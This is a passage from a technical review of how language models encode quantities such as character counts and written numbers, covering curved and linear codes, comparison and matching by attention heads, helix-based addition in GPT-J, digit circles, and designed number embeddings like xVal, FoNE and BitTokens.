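A character count is active at nearly every token, which makes it a poor candidate for superposition in either code, so the model does better to reserve dimensions for it. A line takes one dimension and a curve like Haiku's takes six, in a residual stream that may have thousands. Birth years and elevations are better candidates for sharing dimensions, since each applies to only a small fraction of tokens.

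### How many curves fit together

Much less theory exists on how curves share space than on how single directions do. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, defines the general case, in which the activation is a sum of vectors, one for each quantity, and each vector lies on a curve or surface in that quantity's own subspace. Modell notes that this case has received comparatively little attention when the subspaces have several dimensions.

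Engels and colleagues proved bounds on how many such subspaces fit into d dimensions if the cosine between any two directions from different subspaces is at most δ. Their lower bound grows exponentially with dδ²/n², where n is the dimension of each subspace, so going from one dimension to six divides the exponent by 36. If the true capacity fell that fast, training would strongly favor using as few dimensions as possible. But their upper bound hardly falls as n grows, and they acknowledge the large gap between the two bounds.

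The true figure is probably closer to the upper limit. Choosing the subspaces at random gives a better guarantee, which subtracts a term proportional to n from the exponent instead of dividing the exponent by n². A model with a wide enough residual stream could therefore fit a very large number of six-dimensional curves, provided that few were active at once.

The model has to read the values accurately as well as fit the curves in. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves that a ReLU with a suitable bias can identify the active features, but only when every feature is either 0 or 1. The paper excludes small values because a weakly active feature would look the same as interference. But place codes rely on small values. In the running example, a response of 0.06 from the feature at 23 helps to show that the count is 42, and a threshold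 that removed interference could remove this response too. The loss might be minor because the neighbouring features carry most of the same information, but we can't determine its size from these theorems.

### Dimensions and range in Haiku

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that quantities with smaller ranges need fewer dimensions. Haiku represents several quantities whose ranges differ, which allows a rough test.

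| Quantity | Range | Principal components | Variance captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters since the last line break | 1–150 | 6 | 95% |
| Characters remaining on the line | under 40 | 2 | 92% |
| Length of a token, in the embeddings | 1–14 | 3 | 70% |

About 90% of the way through the network, Haiku also represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word on separate curves in perpendicular subspaces. For values from 1 to 15, both curves bend only moderately, as expected if the suggestion is right.

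The first two rows of the table also fit De and Chaudhuri's formula. If the tuning curves have the same width in characters, the number of dimensions should be proportional to the range, so six dimensions for 150 values implies 1.6 for 40. Token length doesn't fit, since three components miss 30% of the variance among only 14 values. Some of that variance may come from the many other ways long tokens differ from short ones, which averaging embeddings by length doesn't remove.

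Even the agreement between the first two rows is weaker evidence than it seems, because a short stretch of any smooth curve is flatter than the whole and the researchers chose the cutoff of 40 themselves. Comparing different levels of precision over the same range is more informative. Over Haiku's first four layers, the similarity between counts becomes more sharply peaked and the rings grow stronger, as the simulation predicts for a model that makes finer distinctions.

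Comparing models gives a similar but less consistent result. In T-Tech's experiments, Gemma-2-9B had a less precise count than Haiku, and its curve fitted almost entirely into three dimensions. But GPT-2, which had the least precise count of all, had the curve that fitted least well into three dimensions, possibly because its averages contained more unrelated variation.

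## Comparing and adding quantities in each code

Models often need to compare two quantities. To determine who was born first, a model has to find the earlier of two years. To determine that a line has five characters left, it has to recognise a particular gap between the character count and the line width. Magnitude directions are well suited to the first task, which depends on order, but the second depends on a match, which requires a curve.

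### Which quantity is larger

Suppose one position holds two quantities, a and b, along perpendicular directions u₁ and u₂, so that its activation includes g(a)u₁ + g(b)u₂. The dot product with u₁ − u₂ is

g(a) − g(b)

Because g always increases, this is positive exactly when a is larger than b, and a single neuron can apply the threshold. The comparison works only if both quantities are encoded with the same g. If a were on a linear scale and b on a logarithmic one, the boundary between the two answers would be curved, and no single threshold would be right for every pair.

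The two directions also have to differ. If both quantities used the same direction u, their sum would be (g(a) + g(b))u, which stays the same when a and b are swapped. Hindupur and colleagues show that in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an attention head in layer 14 copies the first number to the second number's position and moves it onto a new direction that overlaps much less with the second number's. The residual stream adds the two vectors. In the resulting plane, a straight line separates the pairs in which the first number is larger from those in which it's smaller.

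Qwen compares the numbers in two steps, although a single threshold would be enough at this point. Some feed-forward neurons in layer 14 respond to limited ranges of the two numbers, and others compare the numbers only within such a range. Neurons in layer 15 combine these results into a comparison that works over the whole range. The researchers traced the comparison to six neurons in each layer, and freezing these twelve greatly weakened the effect of changing the numbers in the plane. The inputs lie along magnitude directions, but the first step of the comparison divides the plane into regions, much as a place code divides a line. One possible reason is that the model's scales for the two numbers differ slightly, so several local boundaries fit better than one straight line.

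With three numbers, Qwen uses a third direction and encodes, at the second and third numbers, whether each is the largest so far. An attention head at the end of the prompt then attends to the maximum. In a list such as 3, 10, 60, every number is the largest so far when it appears, and Hindupur and colleagues suggest that the model selects the latest such number. They haven't tested this.

A model can also use a place code to determine which of two counts is larger. In the ten-feature example, multiplying each feature's response by its preferred count and adding the results gives, after rescaling, 41.8 for a count of 42 and 45.7 for a count of 46. This weighted sum is a projection onto one direction, so a model can subtract two such sums just as it would subtract two magnitudes. However, neighbouring counts are only about a ninth as far apart along this direction as along the curve, so the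 method works better for distant counts than for close ones.

### Close comparisons

Any comparison by subtraction is harder when the values are close. Suppose neighbouring values are one unit apart on each magnitude direction and each reading has independent noise with a standard deviation of one unit. The model would then put neighbouring values in the wrong order 24% of the time, values two apart 8% of the time, and values five apart about 0.02% of the time. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and animals and call it the symbolic distance effect.

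Yuchi and colleagues compared pairs of numbers using the logarithms that their linear probes predicted. Accuracy fell once the two numbers differed by less than a factor of two, and it was no better than chance when they were within about 15% of each other. Probes trained directly to identify the larger number usually did better, and much better in four of the seven open models. The models' activations therefore contain finer information about order than the difference between two predicted magnitudes provides.

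Units add a further step. To compare 110 cm with 1.2 m, a model has to combine each number with the size of its unit. On a logarithmic scale, this is still only addition and subtraction:

log 110 + log 0.01 − log 1.2 − log 1

The result is slightly negative, so 1.2 m is longer. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave as if they calculate this sum by using it to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base preferred one length over the other. Across all comparisons, the sum predicted the preferences with an R² of 0.69. For close comparisons, its R² was 0.02, while a regression on which number was larger and which unit was larger reached 0.76.

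When the two cues disagree, as they do for 110 cm and 1.2 m, the model has to weigh one against the other and often gets the answer wrong. Intervening on the differences between the numbers and between the units also shifted the output more effectively than intervening on the converted lengths. The model can therefore represent a quantity on a convenient magnitude scale without using that scale for the whole calculation.

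### Learning an order from neighbouring pairs

A model that places items on a line can infer the order of two items it has never compared. If A is further along than B, and B is further along than C, then A is further along than C. Inferring the order this way is called transitive inference. A model that memorised a separate answer for each pair would still have to learn the answer for A and C.

For example, Singh trained one-layer transformers with about 50,000 parameters to predict which of two items came first in a hidden order of 10, 15 or 20. The training pairs were all neighbours in that order, and the models learned them almost immediately. Accuracy on distant pairs rose later, as the items' vectors lined up in rank order. Without weight decay, the vectors never lined up this way.

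Singh measured confidence as the difference between the model's output scores for the right and wrong answers. Confidence grew steadily with the distance between two items in the order, even when the model already got the pairs right. Subtraction predicts this, because the scores of items i and j on an evenly spaced line differ in proportion to j − i. But Singh took these results from the point in training with the highest accuracy on distant pairs, before the line decayed, so they describe the models at their best.

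The evidence from the pretrained model Qwen2.5-1.5B is weaker. Singh looked for a principal component that matched the order of digits, size adjectives and months. The correlation with rank was about 0.81 for digits and 0.41 for months, with size adjectives in between. The digit order appeared on the second component because "0" lay far from the other digits along the first. If twelve items were placed at random, the best of three components would have a correlation of about 0.4 on average, so the result for months isn't evidence of a line. Singh attributes the low correlation for months to the calendar being a cycle, which is plausible, but this test can't show that. Singh also didn't change the activations to see whether the models use these orders.

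*Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (Geerts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that transitive inference depends on how a model learns the order. The study trained two-layer transformers to compare seven images. When the order stayed fixed throughout training, the models learned it in their weights and could compare distant pairs, and they were more accurate when the items were further apart. When the order changed with every sequence and the model had to find it in the context, training on neighbouring pairs did not lead to transitive inference. The model searched the context for the pair in question and copied its answer, without learning to order the items. Pretraining the model on linear regression problems, which encourage it to give each item a position on a line, made it capable of transitive inference in context.

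In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide the causal evidence that Singh's study lacks. They erased the direction that encodes rank at every layer of small transformers and of Qwen3-32B. This made the models less accurate on orders they had learned in training, such as US states by population, but did little harm when they reasoned step by step from relations in the prompt. Disabling the attention heads that read those relations impaired the step-by-step reasoning but did little harm to accuracy on the learned orders.

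The distance effect also reversed in 15 of 18 language models, where accuracy rose with distance for familiar orders but fell for new orders given in the prompt. A larger gap between two positions makes subtraction easier, but a longer chain of relations gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

### Why a match needs a curve

Matching works differently because the two quantities are often at different positions in the text, so an attention head has to compare them. If its query is simply a and its key is simply b, the score is

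ab

With a = 42, keys of 41, 42 and 50 score 1,722, 1,764 and 2,100. The largest b scores highest, whatever the value of a. Adding constants to the query and key doesn't help, because for any fixed a the score is still a straight-line function of b, which can only be largest at one end of the range.

The smallest repair adds one dimension. If the key is (b, −b²) and the query is (2a, 1), the score is

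2ab − b² = a² − (a − b)²

This score has a single peak at b = a. With a = 42, the keys 41, 42 and 43 score 1,763, 1,764 and 1,763. Replacing the query with (2(a + 5), 1) moves the peak to b = a + 5. The queries still lie on a straight line, but the keys now lie on a parabola. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) credits this method to Barceló and colleagues, who used it in 2024 to let an attention head look up a numbered position.

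*Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) treats the parabola as an approximation to an exact lookup because attention spreads its weight over all the keys. With one key for every count, the correct key gets about 56% of the weight, and multiplying all the scores by five raises this to nearly 99%. The method also needs very long keys. The key for a count of 150 has a length of about 22,500, yet the correct key's score is only 1 higher than its neighbours' scores.

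Normalisation offers another way to bend a line. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) normalises the vector (x, 1, −x, −1), which places x on an arc of a circle. The score for two values is then

(ab + 1)/√((a² + 1)(b² + 1))

The match score equals 1 only when a = b, but large values are so close together on the arc that the score is hardly usable for telling them apart. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) guarantees a minimum gap between the score for an exact match and any other score, but this minimum shrinks roughly as the inverse fourth power of the largest value. For counts of 149 and 150, the actual gap is about one billionth.

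### Rotating a circle

A circle makes a match possible at any fixed offset. Let

v(x) = (cos ωx, sin ωx)

where ω sets how far the vector turns with each step in x. Rotating v(a) through an angle of ωm gives v(a + m), so a single fixed matrix moves every count forward by m. The dot product with v(b) is then

cos ω(a − b + m)

If the range fits within one turn, this has a single peak at b = a + m. An attention head that applies this rotation can detect when the count is m characters short of the line width, for any width.

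A line can't be rotated in this way. A linear operation on a single coordinate can only multiply it, and no multiplier turns every x into x + 5. With a constant coordinate, a matrix can turn (x, 1) into (x + 5, 1), but the score still has no peak. Normalising the line first produces an arc that can be rotated, but the same rotation then adds different amounts to different counts. For example, on an arc centred on 75, with a constant coordinate of 75, the rotation that takes 75 to 80 takes 135 to about 144.

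The sharpness of a match is closely related to precision. For two vectors of length one,

v(a)·v(b) = 1 − ½‖v(a) − v(b)‖²

An error of one count therefore lowers the score by half the squared distance between neighbouring points. So a code with more Fisher information at a given noise level also gives sharper matches. The table compares codes for 150 values, including the four-dimensional curve from the discussion of precision.

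| Code, with all vectors of length one | Dimensions | Score lost when b is off by one |
|---|---|---|
| Centred line with a constant of 75, normalised | 2 | 0.00002–0.00009 |
| One circle | 2 | 0.0009 |
| Circle plus a smaller circle with five laps | 4 | 0.0084 |

Adding circles sharpens the peak, and one matrix can still shift every count by the same amount by rotating each circle through its own angle. Gurnee and colleagues use this to explain how a rippled curve can slide along itself. In their 150-dimensional construction, shifting every coordinate by one place turns the vector for each count into the vector for the next. Shifting a wave doesn't change its frequency, so the operation still works after removing most of the waves.

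### How Haiku detects the end of a line

Claude 3.5 Haiku stores the character count at the current token and the widths of earlier lines at newline tokens. Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 probes for each quantity, one per value, and compared the probes' weight vectors. In the residual stream, the probe for each count was most similar to the probe for the equal line width, but their cosine similarity was at most about 0.25.

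Gurnee and colleagues then passed the vectors for the count through an attention head's query matrix and the vectors for the width through its key matrix. The best matches now had a cosine similarity of about 1, and each count matched a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the newline when the current line is almost full, and the same weights work for any line width. They call heads that do this boundary heads. A random head in the same layer showed almost no pattern.

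A single boundary head's output doesn't determine how many characters remain, because a cosine falls off equally on both sides of its peak. A head that responded most with 11 characters left would respond equally to 5 and 17, and one of Haiku's heads does fail to distinguish those two values. Haiku resolves the ambiguity with sets of about three heads with different offsets. One head's output changes most between 0 and 10 characters remaining and again between 15 and 20, another's between 10 and 20, and another's between 5 and 15. Each head's output lies almost along a straight line, but their sum is an evenly spaced curve in two dimensions.

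Haiku uses this curve to decide where to break lines. Gurnee and colleagues repeated their deletion and replacement tests on the curve's two-dimensional subspace and got much the same results as for the character count.

The comparison also depends on finding the right newline. Some of Haiku's counting heads attend from one newline to the previous one, but they also attend to "@@", a marker used in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew these heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the predicted line break, even though the line's length hadn't changed. Most of the 180 two-character strings the researchers tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive ones were mainly related to code.

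There is less evidence from other models. T-Tech didn't look for boundary heads when it repeated the counting experiments, and the score Bassi and Tomar used to measure how attention heads transform a representation isn't designed to find them. An ideal boundary head could score zero, because a pure rotation leaves the distances between averages unchanged. The score also covers one quantity at a time, whereas a boundary head lines up two. The high scores for indentation in Qwen3-4B therefore show that its heads reshape the representation, but not that they compare anything.

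### Deciding whether the next word fits

Once Haiku has computed how many characters remain on the line, it should break the line if the next word is longer than that. Late in the network, the two quantities lie on nearly straight, perpendicular curves, which helps with this comparison. When Gurnee and colleagues added the average vector for each number of characters remaining to the average vector for each word length, a single plane separated the sums for words that fit from the sums for words that don't.

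Gurnee and colleagues tested the plane on real text and got an AUC of 0.91. This means that if we pick one token that comes before a line break and one that doesn't, the plane ranks them correctly 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from Haiku being wrong about the next word. The result shows that the layout makes the decision easy, but it doesn't show that the model uses this plane to decide. Gurnee and colleagues think words made of several tokens require something more complicated.

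Haiku's boundary heads first reduce the problem to a few dozen values near the end of the line, where a nearly straight code is precise enough. In principle, Haiku could instead use subtraction throughout, by copying the line width to the current token, as Qwen copies the first of two numbers, and then subtracting the count and the word length. But a magnitude direction would then have to distinguish neighbouring values across a range of 150. This may be why the model uses strongly curved codes to find the boundary and nearly straight ones to make the decision.

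### Adding quantities

Magnitude directions make addition simple. If g(x) = x, then au + bu = (a + b)u, so summing the vectors in the residual stream also adds the quantities. On a logarithmic scale, the same operation multiplies the quantities, because log a + log b = log(ab).

An attention head can't add up token lengths directly, because its weights always sum to 1 and its output is therefore an average. Gurnee and colleagues describe a toy counter that gets around this. The head starts with all its attention on the last newline, which contributes nothing to the output. With each new token, a fixed share α of the attention moves from the newline to that token, which contributes its length along one direction. The output is then α times the total number of characters. With α = 0.02, the counter works for up to 50 tokens, because by then all the attention has moved off the newline.

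Haiku's counting heads use a rougher version of this method. One head attends to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line, while indicating a count of 5 to 20 characters. After that, it indicates about 40, the usual length of eight tokens, adjusted down if the tokens are short and up if they are long. Other heads stop attending to the newline earlier or later, so the heads cover different ranges. Heads in the next layer work in much the same way, but also use the first layer's estimate to refine the count.

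On a circle, adding the vectors for a and b doesn't give the vector for a + b. The result points towards the average, (a + b)/2, and its length depends on how far apart a and b are. A rotation can add a fixed amount, but adding two quantities that both vary requires multiplying their coordinates:

cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb

Simply adding activations can't produce these products, so a model that adds numbers stored on circles or helices needs a nonlinear step.

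## Codes that mix the two: how models represent written numbers

A magnitude direction gives a number's rough size, which is usually enough for a sentence such as "the village has 27 houses". But it separates neighbouring numbers poorly, and "27 + 15 =" has exactly one right answer. For written numbers, language models seem to combine a magnitude direction with circles on which positions repeat at regular intervals, so numbers with the same last digit share part of their representation.

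### A line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the sums right, respectively. They ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves, to the residual stream after the first layer. The strongest short waves had periods of 2, 5 and 10. The first principal component also increased nearly linearly with the number from 0 to 99. It jumped at 100, so three-digit numbers seem to have a separate layout.

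Their formula for the activation of a number a combines the two patterns:

h(a) = C·B(a)

B(a) lists a, followed by cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The fitted matrix C maps these nine terms into the residual stream. The sine for T = 2 is zero at every whole number, so the curve has at most eight dimensions. A line plus one circle would trace an ordinary helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call this curve a generalized helix.

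The line is a magnitude direction. The circles are almost a place code, but a feature that peaks at 7 on the period-10 circle also peaks at 17, 27 and 37. Only the period-100 circle gives every number from 0 to 99 its own position.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers took a prompt such as 63 + 15 and replaced the activation at the first number with the formula's prediction for 27. They measured how much this raised the model's score for 42, the sum of 27 and 15. The table gives the average increase at the best layer for addition and three other tasks.

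| Replacement | a + b | a − 23 | a ÷ 5, rounded down | a × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation for the number | 8.34 | 7.45 | 5.48 | 7.86 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 7.05 | 4.55 | 5.16 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 | 6.52 | 4.25 | 4.85 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 | 6.16 | 5.24 | 6.65 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 | 2.93 | 4.55 | 4.84 |

The helix did better than the principal components on addition and subtraction, even though the components come from the real activations. It did worse on multiplication and division, so GPT-J must represent something about numbers that the helix leaves out. Removing the line made little difference, probably because the period-100 circle already indicates rough size. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula cannot fit just anything. Deleting the helix's dimensions hurt addition about as much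 as deleting the whole activation.

### Adding 27 and 15

On each circle, adding 15 means turning the point for 27 by the angle for 15.

| Part of the helix | 27 | 15 | Sum | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 27 | 15 | 42 | Roughly 42 |
| Period 100 | 97.2° | 54° | 151.2° | Near 42 or 142 |
| Period 10 | 252° | 180° | 432° = 72° | Ends in 2 |
| Period 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | Leaves 2 when divided by 5 |
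| Period 2 | 180° | 180° | 360° = 0° | Even |

The line and the period-100 circle only have to be accurate to within about five, because an estimate that close is nearer to 42 than to any other number ending in 2. The line also rules out 142, which has the same position as 42 on all four circles. Adding 7 + 5 goes past a full turn on the period-10 circle, and the period-100 circle still gives 42, so the model doesn't need a separate step to carry the 1.

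On the period-10 circle, 27 is at (−0.31, −0.95) and 15 is at (−1, 0). Multiplying their coordinates, as addition on a circle requires, gives

(−0.31)(−1) − (−0.95)(0) = 0.31

(−0.95)(−1) + (−0.31)(0) = 0.95

and (0.31, 0.95) is the point at 72°, where 2, 12 and 42 lie.

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this procedure the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later ones turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find where the network multiplies the coordinates, so they inferred that step from its inputs and outputs. The sum's helix fits Llama 3.1 8B less well, and they suspect that Llama uses other methods too.

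GPT-J could in principle add using the line alone. The researchers fitted a line to its activations for 0 to 99, with an R² of 0.997, and added positions along it. For sums up to 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. Such low accuracy is expected with this R², because the unexplained 0.3% of the variance corresponds to a typical error of 1.6 for each number and 2.2 for the sum of two. With errors that size, the sum rounds to the right whole number only about 18% of the time.

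The characteristic error of the circles is to be off by exactly 10. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. These answers had the right last digit but the wrong rough size, much as a long folded curve is precise locally but can put a value on the wrong lap. Forgotten carries don't explain these mistakes, since answers were no more likely to be 10 too low when the last digits added up to more than 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the errors to the final readout, in which many neurons raise the scores of answers 10 apart at the same time.

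### Are the circles digits?

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) starts from similar errors. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. It also compared two numbers that differed only in the units digit about as accurately (94%) as two that differed only in the hundreds digit (92%). If the model compared numbers by subtracting their magnitudes, a difference in the hundreds digit should be much easier to detect.

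They trained a separate probe for each digit, with the values 0 to 9 placed around a circle. On held-out numbers up to 2,000, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the first few layers. Mistral reads one digit per token, while Llama has a single token for each number up to 999, so tokenization alone can't explain the result. A probe that placed whole numbers around one circle was right less than 1% of the time, but this isn't strong evidence against a representation of the whole value, because 2,000 positions on a circle are only 0.18° apart. Probes for other bases provide better evidence because they need similar precision to the base 10 probes, and apart from base 5, no other base from 2 to 14 exceeded 16%.

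Levy and Geva's circle for the last digit is the same as the helix's period-10 circle, but the two codes differ for the tens digit. A digit code puts 20 to 29 at a single point, while the helix's period-100 circle moves 3.6° with every number. Levy and Geva's probe would succeed on either, because it could rotate the helix's circle back by four and a half numbers. That would put 20 at 1.55 on the digit scale and 29 at 2.45, so every number from 20 to 29 would round to 2. A better test would compare the step from 28 to 29 with the step from 29 to 30 on the tens circle. The first should be zero and the second 36° with a digit code, while both should be 3.6° with the helix.

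The shorter periods make the last digit more like a set of separate symbols. On the period-10 circle alone, 7 is more than three times as far from 2 as from 8. If the circles with periods 10, 5 and 2 all have radius 1, any two digits are between 2.2 and 3.2 apart. Ten fully separate symbols would need nine dimensions, including those for waves with periods of 3⅓ and 2½. The helix lacks those two waves and uses five dimensions for the last digit. In GPT-J the longer periods are mostly stronger, so its last digits lie between a plain circle and ten separate symbols.

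Neither description explains the base 5 results, where the probes recovered every digit 67% to 72% of the time. The second digit in base 5 repeats every 25 numbers, but neither the four-period helix nor a single circle per decimal digit has that period. The models probably use more waves than either description includes.

Levy and Geva also changed digits inside Llama. In prompts such as "375 + 0 =", they flipped the activation along a probe's two directions. This moves a digit halfway around its circle and should add 5 to it modulo 10, so flipping the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The output was exactly as intended only 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, but about half the outputs were close, typically with the changed digit off by one. A comparable edit along a straight direction gave the exact result less than 1% of the time.

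If the model represents numbers as a helix, the near misses may occur because the edit flips only the period-10 circle. Adding 5 to the last digit also changes whether the number is even, but the period-2 part still encodes the old parity, which could push the answer to a neighbouring digit. Flipping both parts together would test this. Levy and Geva themselves suggest that the model has other representations of the number, or that some information has already moved to later tokens.

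A strong wave of period 10 isn't enough to show that a model has a digit code. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves of periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. They trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same data. The LSTM had the stronger period-10 wave, but a linear probe couldn't recover the last digit from its embeddings better than chance. The same probe scored 85 on the transformer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

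The difference depends on how much the representations of numbers with the same last digit vary. A wave in the Fourier transform requires only that the averages for the ten last digits differ. But if 7, 17 and 27 are far apart in the same directions that separate 7 from 8, the groups overlap and no straight boundary can divide them. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random in proportion to its frequency, the transformer still developed the waves, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance. Number frequency alone can therefore produce the waves, but whether a probe can read the last digit depends on the contexts in which numbers appear.

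### Similar waves across model families

Models learn these patterns before anyone trains them on arithmetic. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports that models trained on addition from scratch were less accurate than pretrained ones, and that giving them only the pretrained number embeddings closed the gap. (An embedding is the vector a token has before the first layer.)

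Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, built a probe designed to detect wave patterns in number embeddings. It identified nearly every number from 0 to 999 in most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models they tested, including numbers left out of the probe's training. Probes that fitted a straight line to the value or its logarithm did worse. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings had little wave structure. It still got only 0.05% of additions wrong, so the waves are evidently not necessary for accurate addition.

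Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, also compared the models with one another. They ranked the waves in each model's number embeddings by strength and found that the top 63 were the same in every model. They chose 63 because it was the largest cutoff with perfect agreement, so the exact figure means little, but the models shared far fewer top waves for randomly chosen words. The distances between number embeddings also matched better across models than the distances between embeddings of other words.

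They call the representations almost perfectly universal and broadly interchangeable. The evidence for interchangeability comes mainly from layers of the same model, where a probe trained on one middle layer usually worked on the others. The embeddings have similar shapes across model families, but the researchers didn't move a number's representation from one family's model into another's. They also left out models with more than 30 billion parameters because they lacked the hardware, which would exclude OLMo 2 32B.

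Two experiments tried to reduce arithmetic errors by making the waves more regular. In Llama 3 1B, Kadlčík and colleagues' probe misread only four embeddings, those for 0, 4, 977 and 999. Adjusting these embeddings to fit the pattern cut the error rate from 17.6% to 13.0% in additions that involved them, and from 8.5% to 7.7% in multiplications. When a model was about to give a wrong answer, Štefánik and colleagues moved its activation towards a vector that their probe read as the right one. At the best layers, this corrected up to 30% of the errors in multiplication and 42% in division.

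The second result is weaker evidence about a model's own ability, because the correction already contains the answer. It does show that later layers can use a number in this form. The embedding repair doesn't give the model any answers, so it is a fairer test of whether cleaner waves help, but it covers only four numbers in one small model.

### The same layout in different subspaces

A number's representation also depends on what the sentence is about. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) placed the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantities, comparisons, sums, counting order, parity and primes. It compared the activations about three quarters of the way through several models, including Qwen2.5-Math.

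The layout stayed much the same from task to task. When one task's averages for each number were rotated, shifted and rescaled to match another's, the average mismatch was about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when the numbers were shuffled. But the layout occupied different dimensions in different tasks. In Qwen2.5-Math, the main dimensions for one task usually captured less than 20% of the variance in another. The closest pair, sentences about the next and the previous number, reached 36% to 42%.

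Hu and colleagues found correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9 between the best-matching combinations of dimensions, and concluded that mostly linear transformations connect the tasks. These correlations can be high by chance when only a few dozen activations are compared across many dimensions, and the researchers don't report a shuffled comparison for them. The low mismatch in the first test is better evidence for a shared layout.

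They also found that the direction separating odd from even numbers was almost perpendicular to the magnitude direction, at 88.8°, while the direction separating primes from composites was at 68.8°. The choice of numbers explains much of this. From 1 to 9, the odd and even numbers both average 5, so a magnitude line adds nothing to the difference between the two groups' average representations. The primes average 4.25 and the composites 6.75, so the same line moves the prime direction away from perpendicular. The angles are consistent with a helix that has parity on its own axis, but they aren't independent evidence for one.

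Štefánik and colleagues found that probes trained on short arithmetic prompts did badly on numbers in ordinary text, while probes trained on ordinary text worked on both.

### Codes built by design

Researchers have to work out which code a pretrained model has learned, but they can also build a code into a model before training and see which tasks become easy.

*xVal* (Golkar, Pettee and colleagues, 2023) gives the model a magnitude direction by design. Every number in the text becomes the same token, and the model multiplies that token's embedding by the number's value. A separate output layer predicts a number's value directly instead of its digits. The scaled embeddings lie on a line through the origin, so normalisation would erase the size of positive numbers if the model didn't also add a position vector. If that vector were perpendicular to the number embedding and equally long, going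 from 0 to 1 would turn the normalised vector by 45°, but going from 4 to 5 would turn it by less than 3°. Inputs therefore have to stay within a small range, roughly −5 to 5.

xVal worked well for quantities that change smoothly. In temperature forecasting, its squared error was 1.75, against 2.14 for the best of four text encodings, and it trained in about half the time. The researchers also asked models for the size of a planet's orbit. For sizes within a gap in the training data, xVal's error was about 25 times smaller than the best text encoding's. For sizes like those in training, it was about 13 times larger than the best. When a model had to look up a number and repeat it, xVal got close but couldn't reproduce it exactly.

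xVal predicted a planet's mass no better than guessing the average every time. The masses were spread evenly from 1 to 5, so that guess gives a mean squared error of 1.33, which is exactly what xVal scored. Two text encodings scored about 0.33, so the data contained information about mass that xVal didn't use. Golkar and colleagues suspect that the mass was very uncertain and that xVal's output, a single value, can't represent several possibilities, but the text encodings' lower error shows that this can't be the whole explanation.

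Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, built the circles into the number embedding instead. Their Fourier number embedding represents each number as a single token made of sine and cosine pairs, with periods of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, plus shorter periods for decimals. The model outputs another set of circles, which a fixed rule reads one digit at a time. There is no separate line for magnitude because the circle with the longest period covers the whole range. Zhou and colleagues report 100% accuracy on more than 100,000 test examples in their arithmetic tasks. For adding six-digit decimals, the method reached 99% accuracy with 64 times less training data than models that split numbers into tokens in standard ways.

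In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) later compared xVal and FoNE directly. They trained small GPT-2-style models on text and number tasks, with numbers from about 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ and up to 15 significant digits. xVal did poorly on every task, even after they put its inputs on a logarithmic scale to fit the range. That range was far wider than in the data xVal's designers used, so the comparison tests exact, general arithmetic rather than performance on smooth scientific data. FoNE learned to add but struggled with multiplication and division.

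Kreitner and colleagues' explanation is that each circle can turn separately in addition. The last digit of a sum, for example, depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. In multiplication, the tens digit of the product depends on both digits of both numbers, so the model has to recover the digits from the circles, multiply and carry, and then convert the result back. Taking logarithms first makes multiplication easy but addition hard. They also tried giving a model both the original and logarithmic versions, without success.

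Kreitner and colleagues' own encoding, BitTokens, did best, with nearly perfect comparison and single-step arithmetic. It stores each number as the 64 binary digits that computers use for decimals, one per dimension, along with the digits of its reciprocal to help with division. This is a digit code in base 2, so it places numbers neither along a line nor on smooth circles. It violates one of the researchers' design criteria, that nearby numbers should have similar codes, since 7 and 8 differ in four binary digits. For averaging a list, ordinary tokens still worked better than any single-token code. The researchers attribute this to the model producing the answer over several steps, refining it one digit at a time.

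## Probing: what a successful readout shows about the code

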